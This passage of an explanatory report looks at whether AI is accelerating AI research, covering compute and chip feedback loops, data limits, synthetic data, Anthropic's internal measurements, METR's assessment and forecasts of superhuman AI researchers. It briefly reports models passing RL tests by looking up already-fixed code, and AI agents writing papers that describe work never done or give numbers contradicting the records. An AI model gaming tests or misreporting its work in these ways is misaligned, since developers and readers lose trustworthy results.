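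METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but how much compute for experiments contributed remains unclear. Outsiders cannot check the finding about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

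### How fast the supply of chips is growing

No leading laboratory has a fixed stock of chips. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, published by Epoch AI. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

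Newer chips are especially good at running trained models. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a laboratory's chips follow the same pattern, its capacity to run AI researchers will grow faster than its capacity to run experiments, even without better algorithms. Research also has to compete with paying customers for computing power. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

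More chips raise the maximum speed of research. In the example with ρ = −0.2, tripling the compute for experiments raises the limit from 32 times today's speed to 96 times. But once labour is so plentiful that only compute limits research, research effort can grow only as fast as compute. By Jones's equation, algorithmic efficiency then eventually grows r times as fast as compute. If r is 1 and compute grows 2.6-fold a year, efficiency also grows 2.6-fold a year, which is close to its growth rate since 2019. In that case, AI would cause a burst of very fast progress, and then the growth rate would gradually return to about what it was before.

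### Better chips and more factories

That assumes the supply of chips keeps growing at its present rate, but AI could speed up that growth too. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two further feedback loops that could continue after software progress runs short of compute. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). Better chips then run more and better AI, which designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, robots also build and run the factories, and mine and transport the raw materials.

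| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months, to train a new model | about 50% | about 10^12 |
| Chip technology | many months, to adapt factories and print chips | about 65% | about 10^6 |
| Chip production | years, to build new factories | about 80% | about 10^5 |

The last column shows how many times each loop could multiply effective compute before nearing physical limits. Forethought calls both the odds and the limits very rough, and the odds leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

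The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns look higher. In the past, r for computer hardware was about 5, measured by computing power per dollar. That figure covers laboratories and equipment as well as people. AI would supply only the thinking, so Forethought expects a lower r, but still above 1. Production has returns of about 1 almost by definition, since twice as many robots and factories can build twice as many new ones. Better robots would raise the figure, though scarce raw materials could lower it. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and at about 90 percent for all three loops.

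The estimates of room for growth come from comparisons with physics and biology. For software, Forethought supposes that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 operations to train, whereas a person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 100,000-fold improvement, and Forethought guesses that a further ten-million-fold improvement might be possible. Chips could improve about a hundredfold with present methods, and a millionfold if they approached Landauer's limit, the least energy that a conventional computer must use to erase one bit of information. Production could expand about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and a further billionfold if solar collectors in space captured the sun's entire output.

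Improvements in chip technology and production on Earth could together multiply computing power by 10^11, which would take more than 26 years at the current growth rate of 2.6-fold a year. Whether AI can make this much faster depends mostly on delays, such as the decades that Ord allows for developing new chipmaking equipment. Forethought argues that the slowest steps need not limit overall growth, since manufacturers can often start printing a new chip design without waiting for new machines, and more capable AI would help shorten the other steps. It points out that fruit fly populations, and therefore the number of fly brains, can double in days, though a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary programs.

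Money is a more immediate limit. Companies' capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that greatly accelerating the production of compute would require dramatic economic changes. AI might cause such changes, but only after it became useful well beyond AI research.

If compute does limit progress, the most likely course may be what Forethought calls the bumpy scenario, in which software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows down. Later, chip technology or chip production starts to accelerate, slowly at first and eventually very fast. In a more gradual scenario, there is no burst, and progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only as the slower feedback loops in chip technology and production take effect. But if software improves a millionfold or more before it slows, AI might shorten the delays in making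 chips so much that there is no noticeable pause. The length of any pause would depend on how soon AI became good at physical work, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

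## Data and feedback from the world as a limit

One objection to an intelligence explosion is that, even with unlimited chips, a model improves only from information it does not already have, and thinking faster does not supply it. A model can work out the consequences of the information it has, and in mathematics that may be enough. But when two possibilities both fit that information, no amount of thinking will settle which is true. For example, if the existing data do not show whether a drug works, a million copies of the model cannot find out until someone gives the drug to patients.

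Developers could run short of information if they use up the text that people have written, lack tasks that a computer can grade reliably, or have to wait for the results of experiments on physical things or on people.

### The supply of text

For years, developers improved language models partly by training them on more text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) projected when the public supply would run out. In a 2024 update, they estimated that the pages in Google's index held about 510 trillion tokens. They judged that 10 to 40 percent of web text was good enough to train on, and that training on it repeatedly could be worth up to five times as much text. They put the resulting stock at about 300 trillion tokens.

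The largest training sets then held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so at that rate they would reach 300 trillion in a little under four years. The projection's median date was 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. With demand growing at the same rate, ten times as much text would have lasted less than three years longer.

That period has now begun, and AI has kept improving. The projection assumed that training a model on the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, and Our World in Data estimates that GPT-6 Astra used about a fiftieth of that. Developers have also found other ways to improve models, such as the reinforcement learning behind Anthropic's gains from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet.

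Good code, mathematics, medical text and text in languages other than English are scarcer than the total amount of text suggests, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025). The paper treats data as the true long-run limit because the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. In a software intelligence explosion, however, the stock of chips is fixed and can process only a limited amount of text each month, so a shortage of text should matter less than it does while laboratories keep buying chips.

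### Text written by models

Developers also get more training data by having models rewrite existing text. A model might turn a web page into a tutorial or a list of questions and answers for another model to train on. This risks model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output produce less varied results with each generation.

Suppose one web page in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model has learned this frequency exactly. If the model writes 1,000 new pages, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, a model trained only on those pages would never learn that the disease exists. Over many generations of models trained this way, more and more rare material would disappear.

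The effect of training on model-written text depends on how the model produces it. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds original text reached the same accuracy at predicting text 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on original text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on the original. Textbook-style material, which a model wrote from keywords instead of a source document, did notably worse on its own, and mixtures containing it showed signs of collapse. These experiments covered only one generation of such training, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve many.

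A frontier laboratory also has no stronger model to learn from. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues tested a similar case on a small scale in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026). They trained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text and had it rewrite that text. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters, the new model predicted other text better than the best model trained on the originals alone. The first model learned how to rewrite from 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, so it may have picked up a little outside knowledge.

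The rewrites contain almost no new facts. They probably help because a model doesn't learn everything from a text the first time, and it learns more when it sees the same facts in another form. Rewriting helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from a different collection of web text. Producing the rewrites takes about two thirds as much compute per token as training a model of the same size on them. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes synthetic data as a way to use compute in place of fresh text, which makes part of the data shortage a shortage of compute.

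*A Tale of Tails* (2024) notes that synthetic data often helps when it comes from a stronger model or one trained for a different purpose. More generally, synthetic text is useful when something outside the model being trained has shaped it, such as a real document, a better model or a filter that removes wrong answers. It does harm when a model is trained only on text that its predecessor wrote from memory.

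### Tasks that a computer can grade

Automatic checks let a model learn from its own attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, many times. A grader runs tests on each attempt. The test results are the source of new information, and the training software uses them to adjust the model's weights so that successful approaches become more likely.

An attempt at a task that is graded only pass or fail yields at most one bit of information, however long the attempt is. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, a company that sells RL tasks, gives an example in which one attempt takes 500,000 tokens and costs $7.50. Using the task five times, with 64 attempts each time, costs $2,400 in compute.

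If a model's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, it learns nothing from comparing them. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, report that developers want a model to succeed at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. At a 2 percent success rate, there is a 73 percent chance that at least one of 64 attempts will work. At 0.1 percent, the chance is only 6 percent, so the laboratory usually pays for 64 attempts that teach the model nothing. As a model improves, it can learn from harder tasks and improve further, but only while developers have suitable harder tasks to give it.

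In some fields, a computer can make such tasks easily. It can multiply two large prime numbers and ask a model to recover them from the product, which is hard to do but easy to check. Realistic office or programming tasks take much more work to make. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, and they said that maintaining quality while increasing production was a major bottleneck. Models also find ways to pass the tests without doing the work, for instance by looking up a later version of a program in which someone has already fixed the bug.

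### From checkable proofs to open-ended work

Mathematics is the field where feedback takes the least time and effort to get. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and another in about 28 minutes.

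The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A proof checker cannot determine whether a statement written in Lean means what mathematicians intend, but experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

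The proof needed no new observations of the world, because the theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already had. The objection is therefore weak in mathematics. Finding a proof may take an enormous amount of compute, but checking whether an attempt has worked is quick.

No checker can determine whether a research question is worth asking. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. Because most evaluations of that possibility use tasks with easily verified answers, where AI has progressed rapidly, they plan to test AI regularly on open-ended work as well.

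Their first test, which produced the two rejected papers on AI research, cannot show that the gap is growing. A larger test confirms that it is wide. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists at American national laboratories for unpublished research directions and for the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had never done or reported numbers that contradicted the records. This test also measured the gap at only one point in time, so it is still uncertain whether the gap is growing.

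People can grade open-ended work, but they do it slowly and inconsistently. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of those that the first accepted. A model trained on such verdicts would learn partly from noise.

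Developers are trying to make more of this work checkable. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) discusses using AI models as judges and grading answers against rubrics, or lists of criteria. The conditions in Welleck's test form such a rubric, and a laboratory could collect many more. Rubrics written by experts add knowledge the model lacks. Without them, a model acting as judge can pass on only its own standards, and current models are poor judges of research.

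Laboratories could also train a model only on what people knew by a certain date, then grade its research ideas by what worked later. This would provide many verdicts at once, but little feedback on ideas that nobody had tried.

### When the wait sets the pace

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example of a delay that faster thinking does not remove. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Suppose a new drug lowers patients' yearly risk of relapse from 10 percent to 8 percent. By a standard formula, a trial has to observe about 630 relapses to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. At an average yearly risk of 9 percent, a trial with 3,500 patients would take about two years to observe that many. If designing the drug took a year, the whole project would take about three years. An AI that designed the drug in an afternoon would shorten the project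 only to about two.

More patients would shorten the trial. With 7,000, it would take about a year, and with 84,000, about a month. But recruiting that many people takes time, and a one-month trial cannot show whether the benefit lasts or side effects appear later. A more capable AI could choose better drugs, so that fewer trials fail, or find a blood test that predicts relapses early. Doctors would still have to wait for relapses the first time they checked whether the test works.

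Kapoor and colleagues think the analysis should start from such delays instead of ending with them. They ask what prevents researchers from testing drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators could change their procedures. Simulations may help a great deal, but they are limited by the knowledge built into them. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses AI agents that build virtual training environments for robots, which reduces the need for human demonstrations. A robot trained this way adapts to the simulation's assumptions instead of to the friction and sensor noise of a real machine, so its developers still have to test it on hardware.

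Tests on existing data can mislead too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

### How far AI research escapes

AI research avoids most of this waiting because its experiments run on computers. A small experiment can show within hours whether a new algorithm saves compute. Large training runs still take months, and experiments need chips, but researchers can check gains in algorithmic efficiency fairly reliably. The feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion therefore depends less on the outside world than research in medicine or robotics does.

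Fast feedback does not guarantee good ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could match a recent discovery by human researchers, a training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents had not seen the discovery and could run experuments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best result was 15 percent of the improvement from the human technique. Since the agents could test their ideas, a lack of experimental results probably does not fully explain the shortfall.

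A laboratory also has to find out whether its models are useful in the outside world. It can measure within days whether customers like a new model, but learning whether the model gives good advice on treating a disease or running a company can take years. A shortage of feedback is therefore more likely to narrow an intelligence explosion than to prevent one. AI could become far better at programming, mathematics and making AI more efficient, while its knowledge of medicine or politics improved only as fast as results came in.

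## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

Since AI research depends little on slow feedback from the outside world, any acceleration should show up inside AI laboratories first. People who say that AI is speeding up research may mean any of four things, each of which can happen without the next: researchers use AI more, they finish a given task faster, a laboratory's research moves faster, or overall progress is accelerating.

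A programmer who has AI write all her code may finish no sooner, because checking the code may take her as long as writing it used to. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, and coding used to take half the time of a research project, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. It may go no faster at all if it was waiting for chips. A laboratory that improves its algorithms twice as fast does not improve its models twice as fast, because part of the models' improvement comes from larger training runs.

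Even a doubling in the pace of overall progress would not necessarily be the start of an explosion. If the pace doubles once and stays there, a graph of capabilities shows a straight line that becomes steeper at one point. In an explosion, the line would keep getting steeper.

### What the laboratories report

Laboratories most often publish figures on how much they use AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its programming agent, Claude Code. OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for internal coding also measures use. It shows how much of its compute OpenAI devotes to AI agents but doesn't measure how much research they produce.

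A later set of measurements covers more than code. Anthropic divided its research work into 378 categories and found that the share AI did under only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent in the five months to August 2026. Delegation to AI grew very quickly, but this is weaker evidence that research sped up, because a researcher may free her own time by handing over a task that AI does slowly.

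*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, but their output grew much less than the agents' hours might suggest, because they could not keep up with the agents. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Programmers have the same problem with code, and human review has become a bottleneck.

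On some individual tasks, the gains are large. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The results are useful for comparing models, but the 52-fold figure depends on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training.

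In another experiment, agents looked for ways a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and closed 23 percent of the performance gap between training with poor supervision and training on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

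Anthropic also tested research judgement, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. Opus 4.5 had scored 51 percent five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers went wrong in a quarter of their decisions, a model with these scores would beat them on about 31 percent of all decisions. The improvement between models is evidence of better judgement, but the 64 percent score does not mean that Claude chooses better than Anthropic's staff do.

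### From more code to more research

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) estimated what it might mean for research. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, a standard economic model gives

gain in research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

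This assumes that each line of code is as useful as before. If only half of the code were that useful, the effective increase would be fourfold and research output would double. Some of the new code is certainly work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would not have spent that time on it without AI.

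The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from a March 2026 poll, in which 130 people on the research teams compared their output using Mythos Preview to what they could have produced without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) objected to the staff survey's size and the framing of its questions, and concluded that the results showed little about the overall level of risk.

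The wording of a survey question can change the answer considerably. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives tentative reasons to think even these figures are too high.

### Trials with and without AI

METR has good reason to distrust such estimates. In early 2025, it ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

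That result is now out of date. In a follow-up with newer models, METR (2026) found that AI does speed programmers up, but it could no longer reliably measure by how much. As AI improves, it gets harder to find programmers willing to work without it for comparison. Those who depend on it may stay out of a trial or withhold the tasks for which they need it most, which makes the measured gain too small. Many also run several agents at once, so an hour of their time can't be assigned to a single task.

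### The trend in task length

METR's time horizon avoids this problem because METR measures it by testing models rather than by asking people how much they benefit. Understanding AI lists the length of the programming tasks that successive models could complete.

| Model | Released | Task length for a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
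| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The length of tasks AI models could complete doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and just under every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. For the later Mythos Preview, METR could say only that this length was at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks to test the model on.

The trend shows that models have improved quickly at one kind of task, but the time horizon varies greatly between kinds. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and a third to half as long for tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. A model with a 12-hour horizon could therefore handle some 240-hour projects of the first type, but only four to six hours of typical company work.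 Tadepalli's estimate of the automated share of research relies on METR's tasks, so it could be off for the same reason.

No one knows how long a time horizon has to be before it changes the pace of research. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that models would reach horizons of about six months in early 2028, and that this would probably be enough for AI companies to double the speed of their internal research. METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled by October 2026, when horizons were still far shorter than six months.

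### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, staff, training compute and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

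The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks, which AI is best at.

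Anthropic had reached a similar figure itself. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. These figures do not independently confirm METR's, because they all come from Anthropic's data.

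If AI has doubled the pace of a whole laboratory, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, assuming that they account for between half and two thirds of the normal growth in capabilities and that training compute stays on its old trend. Cotra rounds this to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.

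If researchers and compute for experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace for several months takes still more labour. Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times as much, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed.

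Anthropic staff have informally reported a speedup of about 12-fold from internal models, which fits. But how much a given speedup of researchers would raise overall progress is as uncertain as the speedup itself. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that speeding up researchers about fivefold would double overall progress. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, which would be about 40-fold. If Anthropic was right, even a 12-fold speedup is too small to explain the doubling, and something else, such as more compute for experiments, must have contributed.

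### How the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. For most of 2026, progress seemed slower than the scenario predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

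METR's assessment changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) within days. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* combined the doubled pace with METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's measured 1.9 gives the same result, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. That put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. Even with the most bullish author's settings, the group's model had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November.

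The group then tried several methods of estimating when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. It defines this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones working without AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own speedup exponentially | mid-2028 |
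| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help to research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors now think that such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

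Most of these methods do not assume an explosion. Progress at the recent pace would be enough to reach the milestone by late 2027 or 2028, so the forecast could be right even if progress stops accelerating. However, the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them rely on Anthropic's data or its employees' estimates of their own productivity.

The earliest date deserves the least weight. The full model simulates many possible futures, and the group discarded those that did not match METR's estimate. Since the model had given that estimate a very low probability, the remaining futures are unusual ones in which almost everything goes fast. When the group also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the forecast moved later. Such a large mismatch between the model and METR's estimate may also mean that the model is wrong. The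 group considered several explanations and reached no firm conclusion.

In the typical remaining case, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the tests in which the best models barely beat chance at comparing research proposals and agents abandoned good ideas after weak experiments. Those tests covered only a few kinds of research, but if AI's judgement is worse than assumed in the model, the date moves later.

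### A steeper line or a curve

The speed-up in the public record could also come from the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI compared several curves by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, including Epoch's own index and METR's time horizon. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and a steeper one for reasoning models. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The task length in METR's measure began doubling faster after o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as we would expect if reasoning models caused the speed-up.

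On this view, a new training method raised the pace, and the pace has been steady since. METR's comparison period began before reasoning models existed, so those models may account for some of the change METR measured. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in spring 2026 that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. Naam calculated that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, which is also compatible with a pace that rose once and then held steady.

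The strongest evidence against a single jump comes from Anthropic's internal models, which the public cannot use. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released Claude models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no other change of pace. That account does not fit once the internal models are included, and the estimated speedup rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. It is reasonable to conclude that Anthropic has sped up, partly because of AI, but it is much less certain whether its pace is still rising.

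A longer record would make it easier to tell whether progress is still accelerating. Suppose a laboratory's models used to gain one point a month on some index and now gain two. If the pace stays at two, the models will gain 6 points in three months and 24 in a year. If the pace doubles again over the year, they will gain about 6.5 points in three months and 35 in a year. The difference would be too small to detect after three months but plain after a year. The scores would have to include internal models, dated by when the laboratory finished them, and come from tests that its developers had not trained the models for.

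To tell whether AI is the cause, outsiders would also need to know how many people worked on the research and how much experimental compute they used over the same months. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as chips, instead of people. Randomly assigning newer or older models to research teams would be a more direct test, provided every team had the same compute.

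Almost all the available data come from company releases, which CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes as patchy and voluntary. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check its measurements. How much the public learns will depend on what these evaluators are allowed to publish. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

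## The argument that shared access removes the advantage of intelligence

Anthropic withheld part of METR's evidence because other developers could have used it to move faster, which matters only if being ahead is worth something. According to the argument from shared access, a lead in intelligence would be worth nothing if everyone could use the same AI. Set out premise by premise, the argument goes like this:

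1. Everyone can use the same AI models.
2. The same model gives each of its users the same intelligence.
3. An advantage means being better placed than a rival.
4. So intelligence no longer separates winners from losers.

The third premise is only a definition. The second must mean that the model's intelligence replaces the user's own, because if a model added the same amount to what each person could already do, the cleverer person would stay ahead. Both factual premises are doubtful, since some people get much more out of a model than others, and developers' staff can use models that nobody else can. But even if both are true, they don't support as strong a conclusion as advocates of shared access need.

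In the business version of the argument, no firm can get a lasting edge from AI, and in the balance-of-power version, nobody can use AI to dominate everyone else. Advocates of the second version usually add that this makes the world safer. The claim about safety is much bigger, because two countries with equal arsenals have no advantage over each other, but a war could still ruin both.

### Valuable, rare and hard to copy

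The business version of the argument relies on a test that Jay Barney, one of its three authors, helped develop in the 1990s. A resource gives a firm a lasting advantage only if it is valuable, rare and hard to copy. Flour is valuable to a bakery but not rare. A popular new pastry is valuable and rare until the shop across the street starts selling it. A long lease on the only shop in a busy railway station meets all three conditions.

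Nicholas Carr (2003) had already made this kind of argument about computers in *IT doesn’t matter, part 1*, first published in the Harvard Business Review. He argued that a resource gives a company an edge by being scarce, and that storing, processing and moving data had become cheap enough for everyone. He was answering managers who assumed that anything as powerful and widespread as information technology must be a source of advantage. By the end of the 1990s, American companies were putting nearly half of their capital spending into it, up from less than 5 percent in 1965. Carr compared computers to railways, the telegraph and electric power, which each gave early adopters an advantage for a short time and then became an ordinary cost of doing business.

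Dreyfuss, Gadson and colleagues, in *The IT Productivity Paradox*, describe Carr's distinction between proprietary technologies, which one company can keep to itself, and infrastructural ones, which are worth more when many companies share them. A frontier model is proprietary while a laboratory keeps it for its own staff, and starts to become infrastructure once the laboratory sells access to everyone.

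*Does Nick Carr Matter?*, a strategy+business review of the book Carr expanded from his article, called his argument flawed but right. Google and Amazon support both parts of that judgment. As Carr would have expected, they stored and processed data on much the same kinds of machine that their competitors could buy, but the way they used those machines let them build businesses that few competitors could match.

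In MIT Sloan Management Review, Wingate, Burns and Barney apply the test to AI. They accept that AI is valuable but argue that it is neither rare nor hard to copy, because they expect anything that might set one company's AI apart to spread. Chips get cheaper, researchers publish their algorithms, and engineers change jobs. Small models catch up with large ones, and according to the article, models with 7 billion parameters already performed as well as earlier ones with 70 billion. Private data looks like the best protection, but they expect that a company will soon need only a little of it to adapt a general model to a new task, and that rivals will easily get that much.

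Part of this argument is weaker than it was in 2025. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion for three months of 2026, so training a frontier model is unlikely to become affordable for everyone soon. But most businesses do not need to train one. A law firm or an insurer only needs access to the models its competitors use, so the argument is much more convincing for these customers than for the laboratories that supply them.

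A firm without AI can be at a serious disadvantage even though having it may not put a firm ahead. Barney writes in the University of Utah's *Don’t look to AI for a competitive advantage* that "all firms will have to respond to AI". A company could be right to spend heavily on AI even if it gained nothing on its rivals, because it would otherwise have fallen behind.

### Why value moves to complements

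When every firm can buy the same intelligence, none can charge extra for it, because customers will pay extra only for something that other firms cannot offer. Profits therefore go to whoever owns the complements of intelligence, the scarce things that make it useful. These become more valuable as intelligence gets cheaper.

Suppose a firm's output is its intelligence multiplied by the strength of its relationships with customers. Firm A has cleverer staff, and Firm B has better relationships. Then both start using an AI that replaces each firm's intelligence with a level of 10.

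| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence before AI | 4 | 2 |
| Customer relationships | 2 | 3 |
| Output before AI | 8 | 6 |
| Output with the same AI | 20 | 30 |

Firm A has lost the advantage its staff gave it, as the argument predicts. But the firms are further apart than before, because the same AI multiplies whatever else each has. Equal intelligence therefore changes which differences between the firms matter, but it does not make their results equal.

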